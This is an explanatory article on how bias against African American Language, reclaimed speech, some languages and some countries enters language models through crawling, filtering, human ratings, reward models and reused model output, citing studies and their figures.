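# How bias enters language models through training text, filtering, human ratings and reused model output

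## How a language model is made and where skew can enter

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given the start of a sentence, it estimates which word is likely to come next. It learns to do this from a corpus, a body of text that can run to trillions of words. *Language Models*, a guide for newcomers (Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith, 2023), distinguishes the model from the products that companies build on it, such as ChatGPT.

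Developers make language models in stages. They collect web pages, discard most of them, train a model on what remains, and then adjust it with example answers and ratings of its replies. Some of the model's output later ends up in the training text for the next model. Any of these stages can favour some people's writing over other people's, often unintentionally. Bias here means a systematic difference in how a system represents or treats groups, dialects, places or opinions. Skew is a narrower term for a measured departure of a share or rate from a stated reference, such as a group's share of the population. Researchers have demonstrated skew at one stage after another since 2016. The later sections follow that order of discovery, which only roughly matches the order of the stages.

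### One post, in one dialect

Suppose someone writes on a car-repair forum, "My cousin be fixing transmissions on the weekend. He good, and he cheap." The post is in African American Language (AAL), which some studies call African American English. Many African Americans use this rule-governed variety of English, but *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) points out that not all of them do and that other people use it too. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) puts the number of speakers at over 30 million.

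The post shows two features of AAL grammar. The "be" in the first sentence is habitual, meaning the cousin does this regularly, whether or not he is under a car right now. The second sentence leaves out "is" before "good", which linguists call a dropped copula. Someone who knows only White Mainstream English, the variety associated with white Americans and common in edited text, may think both are mistakes. A program trained mostly on edited text has few examples of either feature.

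Further down the thread, another member signs off as "the queer mechanic on Elm Street". Here "queer" is reclaimed speech, a word once used as a slur that members of the targeted group now use for themselves. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) cites three levels of reclamation in its literature review: individuals apply the word to themselves, the group adopts it as a symbol, and outsiders accept the new sense. "Queer" is far along in this process. Many other words are not, and they can be friendly or hateful depending on who wrote them, which a program usually cannot determine from the text alone.

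### From web page to chatbot

Most open corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) puts it at around 250 billion pages, with three to five billion more added each month. The post enters the archive only if the crawler reaches the forum. In *Data, Data, and Data*, a lecture on how developers gather text, Held notes that more and more websites now block crawlers that collect for AI. When a forum does this, those crawlers can't collect any of its members' writing.

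Next, a program guesses what language each page is in. According to *OpenLID-v3* (2026), this is usually a fastText classifier, which adds up numerical representations of a text's words and letter sequences and assigns a language from the total. The post could be dropped at this step if the classifier labels it as something other than English. Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, ran a popular identifier called langid.py on tweets they had sorted by how closely the wording matched that of Black or white neighbourhoods. It classed 13.2% of the African-American-aligned tweets as non-English, against 7.6% of the white-aligned ones. They read 300 of the rejected tweets and found only three that were unambiguously in another language.

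The language of short texts is harder to identify, and the two groups' tweets differed in length, so some of that gap could have come from length alone. Blodgett and O'Connor (2017), in *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing*, therefore compared tweets of similar length, with 2,500 from each group in each length band. They also reported that langid.py labelled two AAL tweets as Danish with more than 99.9% confidence, one of them beginning "he woke", with a dropped copula. The table gives the percentage of tweets that each tool recognised as English, with the figure for African-American-aligned tweets first and white-aligned tweets second.

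| Identifier | Up to 5 words | 11 to 15 words | Over 15 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| langid.py | 68.0 / 70.8 | 93.0 / 98.0 | 96.2 / 99.8 |
| IBM Watson | 62.8 / 77.9 | 96.4 / 99.0 | 98.0 / 99.6 |
| Microsoft Azure | 87.6 / 94.2 | 99.6 / 99.9 | 99.5 / 99.9 |
| Twitter's own | 54.0 / 73.7 | 95.7 / 96.0 | 98.5 / 95.1 |

The cousin post has thirteen words. At that length, langid.py failed to identify as English seven in a hundred African-American-aligned tweets and two in a hundred white-aligned ones. Twitter's tool did almost equally well on both groups, and above fifteen words it did better on the African-American-aligned tweets. A forum page carries a whole thread, which normally gives the identifier far more than thirteen words, so the damage to web corpora is probably smaller than the tweet figures suggest. *CommonLID* (2026) repeats the warning that identifiers do worse on non-standard English,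 but the evidence it cites dates from 2017. Deas and colleagues provide more recent support, finding that several kinds of filter, including language filters, score AAL below White Mainstream English.

Pages classified as English then go through more filters. Albalak and colleagues break every filter into a score for each document and a rule for acting on that score, such as keeping a page if its estimated similarity to Wikipedia exceeds 0.9. Held describes scores from hand-written rules, from small language models that give lower scores to pages whose wording would be surprising in Wikipedia, and from classifiers trained to tell good text from bad. For GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, the developers kept the crawled pages that a classifier rated as similar to pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted.

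The thread could be filtered out at several points. If a banned-word list contains "queer", the whole page is removed, including the discussion of transmissions. A toxicity classifier, which learned from people's labels of what is offensive, may score the dialect itself as rude, and a quality classifier may score it as unlike good writing. Most pages are normally removed. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), which documents every stage of its model's construction, reports that 252.6 billion crawled documents were reduced to 38.8 billion by simple rules and an English filter. The question is whether pages in AAL are removed more often than others. A page can also lose influence without being removed. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes sorting pages into quality bands and drawing progressively fewer from the lower ones.

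The model then gains most of its knowledge of language by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). After each prediction, the training program adjusts the model according to how far off it was. The Olmo 3 models trained this way on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. If "he good" is rare in the text left after filtering, the model learns that "good" is unlikely to follow "he". This training produces a base model, which can continue a text but has not yet learned to behave like an assistant.

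Post-training teaches the model to answer questions. Developers first train it on example answers. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that the Olmo 3 recipe uses 2.1 million of them. People write or select some of these answers, and other models write many more. Held mentions one set of 1,000 hand-picked examples and another of 52,000 generated by an OpenAI model. A question in the cousin post's dialect may well appear in such a set, but the answer will be in the English its writer, human or model, tends to use.

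After that, raters compare pairs of answers, about 150,000 pairs in the Olmo 3 recipe, and training shifts the model towards the answers they prefer. Many developers first train a reward model to imitate the raters and score new answers. The forum post itself is no longer used at this stage, but an answer that sounds like it can be rated lower. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that all 17 reward models tested scored text machine-translated into African American Language (AAL) below the White Mainstream English original, though the models differed on which version they scored higher when people had written both.

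When the chatbot is in use, a guardrail, usually a separate model, may block prompts or answers that it scores as harmful. A user who pastes in the thread and asks who repairs transmissions could be blocked this way. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested four moderation systems and four general-purpose models on 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs and marked as reclaimed or derogatory by members of the communities concerned. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the systems' agreement with the community members ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, and was lowest for the slur reclaimed in Black communities. One guardrail, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use. WildGuard was built to judge requests to a chatbot, so free-standing posts are not quite a fair test of it, and the three slurs are harsher than "queer". But agreement was low across all the systems,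 which one badly matched tool is unlikely to explain.

If a guardrail blocks the cousin post, which contains no slur, the dialect may be responsible, or the program may simply react badly to any unfamiliar string. *Not Safe for All* (2026), an audit of image generators, controls for this by adding random typos to standard-English prompts until a similarity measure places them as far from the originals as the dialect versions are. Any remaining difference in blocking between the typo prompts and the dialect prompts is then better evidence about the effect of dialect.

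Finally, developers reuse model output as training text. The Laguna developers do this in all their training stages. A model that rewrites the forum thread for this purpose might produce "My cousin repairs transmissions on weekends. He is skilled and affordable", which keeps the information but loses the dialect. Asking the model for AAL does not fully solve this. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models tend to use too little of its grammar while still reproducing stereotypes about its speakers. Over several rounds of such training, rare content can disappear entirely, which researchers call model collapse.

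### Skew against which reference?

How large a skew looks depends heavily on what it is compared with. One example is C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, which Google made by filtering one Common Crawl snapshot. Deas and colleagues ran a dialect classifier over it and found African American Language (AAL) in about 0.07% of documents.

Thirty million AAL speakers are roughly 9% of the US population, which is more than a hundred times AAL's share of C4. Comparing C4 with the share of web users would give a different result. Blodgett and O'Connor note that African Americans, 13.3% of the population, were over-represented on Twitter in its early years, so their population share would be too low a benchmark for text from that site. But AAL speakers also write a great deal in White Mainstream English, as job applications and news articles usually require, so AAL's share of documents is likely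 to be lower than its share of speakers. A closer reference for the effect of filtering is the same corpus without its banned-word list, where the AAL share was 0.11%, about half again as high as in C4.

All of these comparisons are legitimate, but the one showing a hundredfold gap is the wrong one for judging the word list's effect, because most of that gap existed before the list was applied.

The 0.07% figure is uncertain. Three annotators, all native AAL speakers, read a sample of the C4 texts the classifier had flagged as AAL. They found recognisable AAL features in 44.7% of texts with a classifier probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23.0% of those above 0.9. Many of the other texts were lists of search terms and artists' names. The true share may well be lower than 0.07%, unless the classifier also misses much AAL.

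### What is in the data, what a filter removes, how the model behaves

Studies of bias in language models measure at least three things: what a corpus contains, what a filter removes, and what the finished model does. Readers often mistake a result about one for a result about another.

Deas and colleagues tested 16 automated filters and found that 13 were more likely to remove African American Language (AAL) than White Mainstream English. Two of the three exceptions had used Wikipedia as a model of good text, which is surprising given how such filters work. Most of the filters also favoured transcripts of natural AAL conversation over tweets and song lyrics. But few such transcripts exist online for the filters to keep, and the researchers suspect that the choice of sources affects what the corpus contains more than filtering does.

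In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran four training filters and three guardrails over sentences from Common Crawl. A word list of sexual terms, also used to build C4, flagged 76.8% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. These rates are high partly because the comparison included only sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged. Two student annotators would have kept 88.5% of the filter-flagged sentences they read. This is good evidence that the filters remove harmless text unevenly, although two students cannot represent everyone. The study does not show how a model trained on the remaining text would behave, because the researchers did not train one.

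Testing a finished model can reveal a skew without showing which stage of training caused it. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* gave six open models the opening "But I ain't doing no dishes" and two possible continuations. Five chose "I'm going to stay in my room" over "Imma stay in my room", and across thousands of real tweets all six leaned towards the standard version. All six had already been through post-training, so the result cannot show whether the lean came from the corpus, the example answers or the raters. The test also assumes that a continuation should match the dialect of the text before it. That seems right when the model is finishing a user's own sentence. It is less clear for a chatbot's replies, since the paper cites a 2025 study in which African American users preferred chatbots that answer in White Mainstream English.

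Measurements of an early stage and of the finished model sometimes show opposite effects. Most filters are harsher on AAL, but Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, found that two finished models refused fewer requests when the instructions imitated the dialect. To link an early stage to a finished model's behaviour, researchers have to train models that differ only in that stage and compare them. Albalak and colleagues observe that few organisations can afford such experiments at scale, and that many of those that can don't publish their findings.

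## Training text that over-represents some people and places (from 2016)

Making a corpus larger does not by itself make it fair, though researchers could once hope it would. Averaging over billions of pages removes errors that are independent of each other, such as prejudices that differ from one writer to the next, but not errors that most of the writers share. If 84% of web sentences about nurses call the nurse "she", a sample of a thousand sentences gives roughly that percentage, and a sample of a billion gives it almost exactly.

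### Stereotypes in word vectors

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, looked for gender stereotypes in a place where one might have hoped to find few, a corpus of Google News articles written largely by professional journalists. They studied a word embedding, a forerunner of today's language models that represents each word as a list of numbers, called a vector. Words that occur in similar surroundings get similar vectors. The differences between vectors also carry meaning. Subtracting "woman" from "man" gives nearly the same result as subtracting "queen" from "king", so a program can solve "man is to king as woman is to x" by arithmetic. The same arithmetic gave

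man − woman ≈ computer programmer − homemaker

and it matched "father" and "doctor" with "mother" and "nurse".

These puzzles slightly exaggerate the bias. The usual software for solving them excludes the question's own words from the possible answers, so "man is to doctor as woman is to x" can never return "doctor". Bolukbasi and colleagues avoided this flaw with a second measure, how far each occupation lay along the direction from "he" to "she". Homemaker, nurse and receptionist were at the "she" extreme, and maestro, skipper and protege were at the "he" extreme. Crowd workers in the United States agreed that the placements reflected common stereotypes.

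A year later, Caliskan and colleagues adapted a psychological test, the Implicit Association Test, to embeddings. The original test times people as they respond to words, and faster responses to a pairing suggest a stronger association. The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) replaces response times with the similarity of vectors. As *Are We Consistently Biased?* (2019) explains, each of WEAT's ten tests needs four lists: two of target words, such as male and female names, and two of attributes, such as pleasant and unpleasant words. Each target word's score is its average similarity to the first attribute list minus its average similarity to the second. The test statistic is the sum of the scores for one target list minus the sum for the other, and a result near zero means that the two target lists have similar associations.

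*A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2022) reports, for example, that "brother", "father" and "grandfather" were closer to words about science than female terms were. According to *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018), embeddings trained on large public corpora, including Wikipedia and Google News, consistently reproduced the human biases that the psychological test measures. That consistency counts against the averaging argument, because encyclopaedia editors and journalists write very different text, yet it contained similar stereotypes.

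### How prediction copies the counts

A language model learns these patterns because its training rewards it for doing so. In an invented corpus, for example, the words "The nurse said that" come before a pronoun 1,000 times.

| Next word | Count | Count in a corpus ten times larger | Best prediction in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| she | 840 | 8,400 | 84% |
| he | 160 | 1,600 | 16% |

At each example, the model gives every possible next word a probability. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. If q is the probability of "she" and the rest goes to "he", the average penalty is

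−0.84 ln q − 0.16 ln(1 − q)

The penalty is lowest, at about 0.44, when q is 0.84. A model that gave the two pronouns equal chances would have a penalty of 0.69, and training would push q towards 0.84. Using ten times as much text from the same sources would not change the best value of q.

Real models generalise from similar contexts rather than keeping a separate tally for each phrase, and this sometimes corrects a misleading count. Bolukbasi and colleagues point out that "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", because people tend to leave common assumptions unsaid. Judging by those counts alone, nursing would look like a male job. The embedding still placed "nurse" closer to "female", because it draws on all the contexts in which a word appears.

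Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter*, showed how such learning affects the text a model writes. They gave GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, ten kinds of unfinished sentence, such as "The woman worked as" and "The gay person was known for", and collected 500 continuations for each group in each of two contexts, occupation and respect. They then scored the continuations for regard, meaning the impression of the group that the text would give a reader. Ordinary sentiment scores miss much of this, because a sentence such as "XYZ was a pimp and her friend was happy" can be cheerful and still reflect badly on XYZ.

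When the sentence was about occupations, GPT-2 wrote more negatively about Black people, women and gay people than about white people, men and straight people. When it was about respect, GPT-2 wrote more negatively about men than about women. In one published pair of continuations, a Black man worked as a pimp and a white man as a police officer, a judge and president of the United States. The researchers chose that pair as an illustration, and it came from a larger version of GPT-2 than the one used for the statistics. The sizes of the gaps are also uncertain, because the classifier that scored regard was trained on only 212 sentences and was right on about 79% of 30 test sentences.

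An older Google model showed smaller differences between groups than GPT-2. It was trained on a benchmark made of news text, while GPT-2 was trained on pages shared on Reddit. The two models also had different architectures, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the training text from that of the architecture.

### Who writes the pages and who picks them

WebText, the corpus used to train GPT-2, consisted of pages that Reddit users had linked to. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2016 survey in which 67% of Reddit's users in the United States were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. It also cites surveys in which women and girls made up 8.8% to 15% of Wikipedia editors. Bolukbasi and colleagues mention research finding that Wikipedia articles about women more often bring up the subject's gender, her husband and her husband's job.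 This pattern could come from the published sources editors rely on rather than from the gender imbalance among editors.

Bender and colleagues used such figures to argue that size does not guarantee diversity. Internet access is uneven, so younger people and people in richer countries write more of the web. Harassment drives some people off the large sites, and moderation can make this worse. The paper cites cases in which Twitter suspended people who had received death threats but not the accounts that sent them. People who leave may start their own forums or blogs, but a crawler that follows links is less likely to find a site that few others link to. The paper's example is a community of older bloggers who write about age discrimination. Filters then remove some of what the crawler finds. More crawling does not help much, because each of these steps favours the same people.

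Each step in the argument is plausible, but the paper measures few of them. Its boldest claim is that white supremacist, misogynistic and ageist views are more common in the training data than in the population. Bender and colleagues support this indirectly, citing a count of 63,000 documents from banned Reddit forums and 272,000 from unreliable news sites in GPT-2's training data. These counts don't establish over-representation without a comparable estimate of the public's views.

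They recommend that developers choose what to include, instead of collecting everything and weeding it afterwards, and collect only as much as they can document. They call the alternative "documentation debt", where nobody described the corpus at the start and it is now too large to describe. The developers of Olmo 3 have since documented how they built a corpus of billions of pages, so size alone does not rule out documentation, though recording how a corpus was built is still much easier than knowing what is in it.

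### Which languages fill Common Crawl

Language is the easiest part of a web corpus to count. Common Crawl runs a detector that recognises 160 languages and can assign up to three to a page (Vaughan, 2025). *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a test of models in 30 languages, lists each language's share of a March 2026 crawl beside its number of speakers, including second-language speakers. The last column below divides one by the other.

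| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of pages (%) | Share per 100 million speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | over 1,500 | 41.06 | under 2.8 |
| German | 135 | 5.98 | 4.4 |
| Japanese | 125 | 5.72 | 4.6 |
| Chinese (simplified) | 1,100 | 4.99 | 0.45 |
| Spanish | 560 | 4.66 | 0.83 |
| Czech | 10 | 1.15 | 11.5 |
| Indonesian | 200 | 1.10 | 0.55 |
| Arabic | 370 | 0.65 | 0.18 |
| Nepali | 32 | 0.053 | 0.17 |

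English has by far the most pages, but per speaker it has fewer than German or Japanese and about a quarter as many as Czech. Arabic has about a fifteenth as many pages per speaker as English. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (Wilson, Mair and colleagues, 2026) compares each language's share of pages with its share of the world's speakers and shows a similar pattern. English has 42.1% of pages and 18.5% of speakers, while Arabic has 0.7% of pages and 4.1% of speakers.

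Some of this skew comes from the web and some from the crawler, and it is hard to say how much comes from each. W3Techs, which surveys websites, found English on 49.5% of them in August 2026, which would make Common Crawl slightly less English than the web. *WWW State of Multilingualism*, by OBDILCI, an observatory of languages online, estimates that only about 20% of web pages are in English and 19% are in Chinese. By that estimate, English's share of the crawl is twice its share of the web. W3Techs counts sites while OBDILCI counts pages, so a large site in several languages affects the two figures differently.

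Common Crawl (2024) acknowledged that its data "has always been biased towards English content" and asked speakers of other languages to suggest websites. By the time of Vaughan's post, 67 people had supplied more than 4,700 addresses. Each address can lead the crawler to many more pages, but the gap is very large. Fijian and Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan, each have about 0.0001% of the pages, which would be about 2,200 of the 2.2 billion pages in the November 2026 Common Crawl archive.

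Burkert and colleagues found that a language's share of the crawl predicts how well models translate it. They had more than 50 models translate English texts into 29 other languages and back, then compared the results with the originals. The correlation between translation quality and the logarithm of the language's share was 0.86. Scarce text is probably only part of the reason, since the leading laboratories also do dedicated post-training for the languages with the most pages. The disadvantage for rare languages has been shrinking with successive models.

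Counts by language don't show which variety of a language a page uses, who published it or whether AI helped write it. They count AAL as English, for example. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) reports that state media supply between 0.2% and 0.6% of the English pages in FineWeb, a filtered version of Common Crawl. Based on figures in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), about a third of Common Crawl's English-only pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text by August 2026. Place is harder to count than language. Common Crawl's statistics assign web addresses to continents by their endings, which works for .ng or .pk but not for .com.

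### Countries that models underpredict

Schwöbel, Golebiowski and colleagues (2023), in *Geographical Erasure in Language Generation*, got round this by counting the places that a text mentions. They gave a model an opening such as "I live in" and recorded the probability of each of 127 country names as the next words, rescaled so that the probabilities added up to one. They compared these with each country's share of the world's English speakers, because the models had learned from English text. A country counts as erased if its share of speakers is more than three times the probability the model gives it. The total erasure is the sum, over the erased countries, of

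(share of speakers) × ln(share of speakers ÷ model's probability)

*On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (2026) illustrates the standard behind this formula: if 10% of English speakers are Indian, the model should complete "I live in" with "India" 10% of the time. If it did so only 2% of the time, the ratio would be five, and India would count as erased and add 0.10 × ln 5, or about 0.16, to the total.

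GPT-2 gave "I live in Canada" nine times the probability of "I live in Pakistan", although Pakistan has almost four times as many English speakers. Schwöbel and colleagues tested ten models with 955 versions of the opening "I live in". For each of 22 countries, at least one model gave a probability far too low for the country's number of English speakers. All ten models did this for Eswatini, Madagascar, Nigeria, Pakistan and Uganda. The models ranged from 117 million to 20 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and size made little difference.

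The researchers then counted country names in the Pile, the public corpus used to train some of the models. The largest of these models and the corpus both had an erasure of 0.46 when measured against English speakers. The model's erasure was only 0.08 when measured against the corpus, so it matched the Pile's geography quite closely. The researchers note that this is a correlation, since they did not retrain a model on different text. The figures for English speakers also often rely on self-reports and are missing for much of central Africa. Names that the model splits into several tokens tend to get lower probabilities, which may account for part of the result.

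### How the crawl describes groups

A corpus can mention a group often and still describe it negatively. In *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification*, Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues (2025) searched more than three million English documents from Common Crawl for 97 words that refer to groups of people. A small model discarded matches that weren't about people, such as "Asian cuisine" and "blind date". A second model classified whether each remaining sentence showed the group in a positive, neutral or negative light. This applies the regard measure of Sheng and colleagues to training text.

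To find the words typical of a group, the researchers divided each word's frequency in sentences about that group by its average frequency across comparable groups. For "Arab", this mostly produced names such as "Palestinian" and "Lebanon". When they also took regard into account, "terrorist" and "bomb" were typical of the negative sentences, and "generosity" and "hospitality" of the positive ones.

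Among the racial and ethnic groups, "white" had the largest share of negative sentences, over 20%, with "supremacist" and "racists" among its typical words. This seems at odds with Bender and colleagues' argument that the web favours dominant groups, but the same habit that makes "male nurse" common probably explains much of it. Writers seldom mention that a person is white unless race matters to the story, as in a report of a racist attack, and the method finds white people only when the text calls them white.

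Udagawa and colleagues then deleted negative sentences until they made up at most 1% of the sentences about each group. The frequency of "supremacist" in sentences about white people fell to 19% of its original level, and that of "terrorist" in sentences about Arabs fell to 46%. Their examples of sentences to remove include a report that three white men made racist comments while assaulting someone. Removing such reports would make the corpus less negative about white people but also less informative about racist violence. The researchers did not train a model on the rebalanced text, so how one would behave is unknown. They had also trained their regard classifier on another language model's judgements, so it may have picked up that model's biases.

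### Data or design

In June 2020, AI researchers argued publicly about whether biased data fully explains bias in machine learning. An image program called PULSE had turned a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama into the face of a white man. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, wrote on Twitter that machine learning systems are biased when their data is biased, and that PULSE would make everyone look African if its training photographs came from Senegal. Timnit Gebru, then co-leader of Google's ethical AI team, replied that the harms of machine learning cannot be attributed to datasets alone. LeCun answered that his remark had concerned only PULSE, and agreed that a model's architecture and training objective can also cause bias.

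LeCun and Gebru were partly answering different questions. LeCun was explaining why a particular program produced white faces, while Gebru was objecting to an account of harm that leaves out the people who choose the data, build the system and decide where to use it. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which Gebru co-wrote the following year, discusses data at length, but it treats developers as responsible for the decision to take whatever the web offers.

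Sara Hooker, another machine learning researcher, made a more technical case in 2021 against the view that bias comes only from data. As Schwöbel and colleagues summarise her argument, a model's architecture and training method determine how it uses its data, and so whether a bias in the data shrinks or grows. One of Hooker's examples was compression, in which developers remove most of a model's parameters to make it cheaper to run. Average accuracy may hardly change, while errors rise for groups that are rare in the data.

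There is evidence for both positions. The near match between the Pile and the model's country predictions suggests that, for simple frequencies, the training text largely determines what the model predicts. But *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* cites image-labelling models that showed more gender bias than the data they learned from. Schwöbel and colleagues also reduced erasure a good deal without changing the original corpus. They gave GPT-2 a little extra training with their erasure formula as the penalty, which made the model about 5% worse at predicting ordinary text on a standard measure.

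The designer's choice of rule for picking words can enlarge a skew already in the text. A program that always chooses the most likely word would turn the 84% in the nurse example into 100%.

### What outsiders can see of commercial corpora

Researchers could do these counts because Common Crawl and the Pile are public. The companies behind the leading chatbots do not publish their corpora, so outsiders have to guess what they contain from the public part. Burkert and colleagues use a language's share of Common Crawl to estimate its share of training text. This leaves out licensed books, customers' conversations and model-written text, and does not account for any decision to repeat some sources more often than others.

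The European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content since August 2025, although they have until August 2027 for models that were already on the market. Under the European Commission's template, developers must name the main public datasets and disclose whether they used licensed data, customers' data or synthetic text. They must also list the top 10% of the web domains they crawled, ranked by how much content they took, though small companies can give a shorter list. Developers report total size only in broad bands, such as one billion to ten trillion tokens.

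An outsider can learn from such a summary whether Reddit or a Nigerian newspaper was among the most heavily used sites. The template does not require the amount of text in each dialect or about each group, or a count of what the filters removed. An outsider would need the corpus to repeat Schwöbel and colleagues' comparison of a model with its training text.

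## Toxicity labels that mark dialect as offensive (from 2019)

Most of the labels used to train toxicity classifiers come from crowd workers. A few workers read each post, usually without knowing who wrote it, and the majority answer becomes its label. Researchers then train the classifier to reproduce these labels and count any mismatch as an error. If most of the workers misread a harmless post as abuse, flagging that post counts as correct.

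Sap, Card and colleagues tested Perspective, a widely used classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit, in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019). It gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" 95%. In African American Language (AAL), "his ass" can simply mean "him", and speakers of the dialect do not hear the sentence as rude.

### What two collections of tweets taught classifiers

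Sap and colleagues examined two collections of tweets that many researchers had used to train classifiers. The first has about 25,000 tweets, found by searching Twitter for 1,000 terms from an online database of hate speech. At least three workers sorted each tweet as hate speech, offensive or neither. The second has about 100,000 tweets, which five workers each labelled as hateful, abusive, spam or none of these. Sap and colleagues estimated each tweet's dialect with a model that Blodgett, Green and O'Connor had built in 2016 from tweets and census data.

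The estimated probability of AAL correlated much more strongly with labels for rudeness than with labels for hatred. In the first collection, its correlation was 0.42 with "offensive" and slightly below zero with "hate speech". In the second, it was 0.355 with "abusive" and 0.14 with "hateful".

A correlation does not prove that the raters misjudged the tweets. A search for slurs may bring in AAL tweets that use reclaimed ones, which would be an unrepresentative sample of the dialect. Sap and colleagues also acknowledge assuming that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another. To check whether a single word was responsible, they recalculated the correlations for every word in turn, leaving out the tweets that contained it. Almost all the correlations held. The exception was the correlation for "hateful", which fell from 0.14 to 0.05 without the tweets containing a reclaimed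 form of the n-word.

They then trained a classifier on each collection and tested it on tweets not used in training. The table gives each kind of error as a percentage of the tweets that the raters had labelled differently.

| Classifier's error | AAL tweets | White-aligned tweets |
|---|---|---|
| First collection: wrongly "offensive" | 46.3 | 9.0 |
| First collection: wrongly "neither" | 1.1 | 7.9 |
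| Second collection: wrongly "abusive" | 26.0 | 4.5 |
| Second collection: wrongly "none" | 4.2 | 30.5 |

These errors are measured against the raters' own labels, so they come on top of any errors the raters made. The first classifier flagged nearly half of the AAL tweets that raters had not objected to. Most AAL tweets in its training data were labeled "offensive", so flagging anything that resembled AAL usually matched the label. The classifiers also missed a larger share of the tweets that raters had objected to when those tweets were white-aligned than when they were AAL. Overall accuracy does not reveal the problem, since the first classifier correctly labeled 94.3% of AAL tweets and only 87.5% of white-aligned ones.

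The skew also appeared in tweets that nobody had selected for rudeness. Across 56 million of them, the first classifier gave AAL tweets an average probability of 38.7% of being offensive, compared with 18.5% for white-aligned tweets. Sap and colleagues also ran it on tweets by survey participants who had stated their race, and the averages were 20.0% for African Americans and 13.5% for white people. This gap is smaller, probably because many African Americans often tweet in White Mainstream English. The survey result is also more reliable, because it does not depend on a program's guess about dialect.

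Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets, and every classifier flagged African American Language (AAL) at substantially higher rates. Davidson and Weber had helped build the first of the two collections that Sap and colleagues examined.

### Telling raters the dialect

If raters flag AAL because they don't recognise it, telling them that a tweet is probably in AAL should make them flag it less often. To test this, Sap and colleagues recruited three separate groups of new workers to rate 1,351 tweets. One group saw only the tweet, another also saw a program's estimate of its dialect, and the third saw the tweet with its author's likely race. Workers in all three groups said whether each tweet offended them and whether it could offend anyone.

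Workers who knew neither the dialect nor the likely race answered that an AAL tweet could offend someone 42.5% of the time. This fell to 33.1% among workers who knew the dialect and 30.1% among those who knew the likely race. Workers' own reactions changed less. They were offended themselves 26.9% of the time with no information, 23.2% with the dialect and 18.0% with the race, and the drop for dialect could be due to chance.

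The instructions named the dialect and also told workers that certain words, and the suffix "-ass", are harmless in AAL. The experiment therefore shows that raters respond to the dialect label and a short lesson in AAL together, but it cannot separate their effects. Sap and colleagues note that some workers may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. Ratings of the same tweets by AAL speakers would have shown whether the lower figures were also more accurate. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey of the field, adds that telling raters about an author's dialect or race can sometimes reinforce their prejudices.

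### Who finds AAL offensive

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 people in the United States to rate 15 posts, five of them in AAL without swearing, and then to answer questions about their beliefs. Black and white participants did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the AAL posts, although the researchers had expected Black participants to judge them more leniently.

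Participants who scored higher on a measure of racist beliefs, such as denying that racial inequality exists, were much less likely to rate anti-Black posts as racist (a correlation of −0.57) and slightly more likely to rate AAL posts as racist (a correlation of 0.09). The square of a correlation gives the proportion of variation it accounts for, which is about a third for the anti-Black posts and less than 1% for the AAL posts. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of automated moderation, reports both associations in one sentence without their sizes, so a reader could easily take them to be equally strong.

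In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six raters for each post to imitate how researchers usually collect labels. Conservative raters found the AAL posts more offensive and more racist than liberal raters did. But these posts could include swearing, and conservatives in the first study had also found swearing more offensive in non-AAL posts. Their ratings of racism rose most for posts containing a reclaimed form of the n-word. Some of the apparent reaction to dialect may therefore be a reaction to a few specific words.

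The similarity between Black and white raters is weak evidence because the first study included only five AAL posts. Still, it suggests that a more diverse panel may not be enough, and that raters of any race may need to learn how AAL speakers use the words in question.

### When the label depends on the author

Even a perfectly informed rater may be unable to label reclaimed speech from the text alone. In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) started from apparently harmless uses of LGBTQ+ slurs in tweets by people with non-binary pronouns in their profiles. They turned 109 of these tweets into templates by replacing the slur with a blank, then filled the blanks with eight different slurs, including "queer". Six gender-queer annotators shared the work of judging each sentence twice, first supposing that the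 author belonged to the group the slur refers to, and then supposing that the author did not.

They considered 15.5% of the sentences harmful if written by a member of the group and 82.4% harmful if written by an outsider. For most of these sentences, then, a single label for all authors would be wrong for either members or outsiders.

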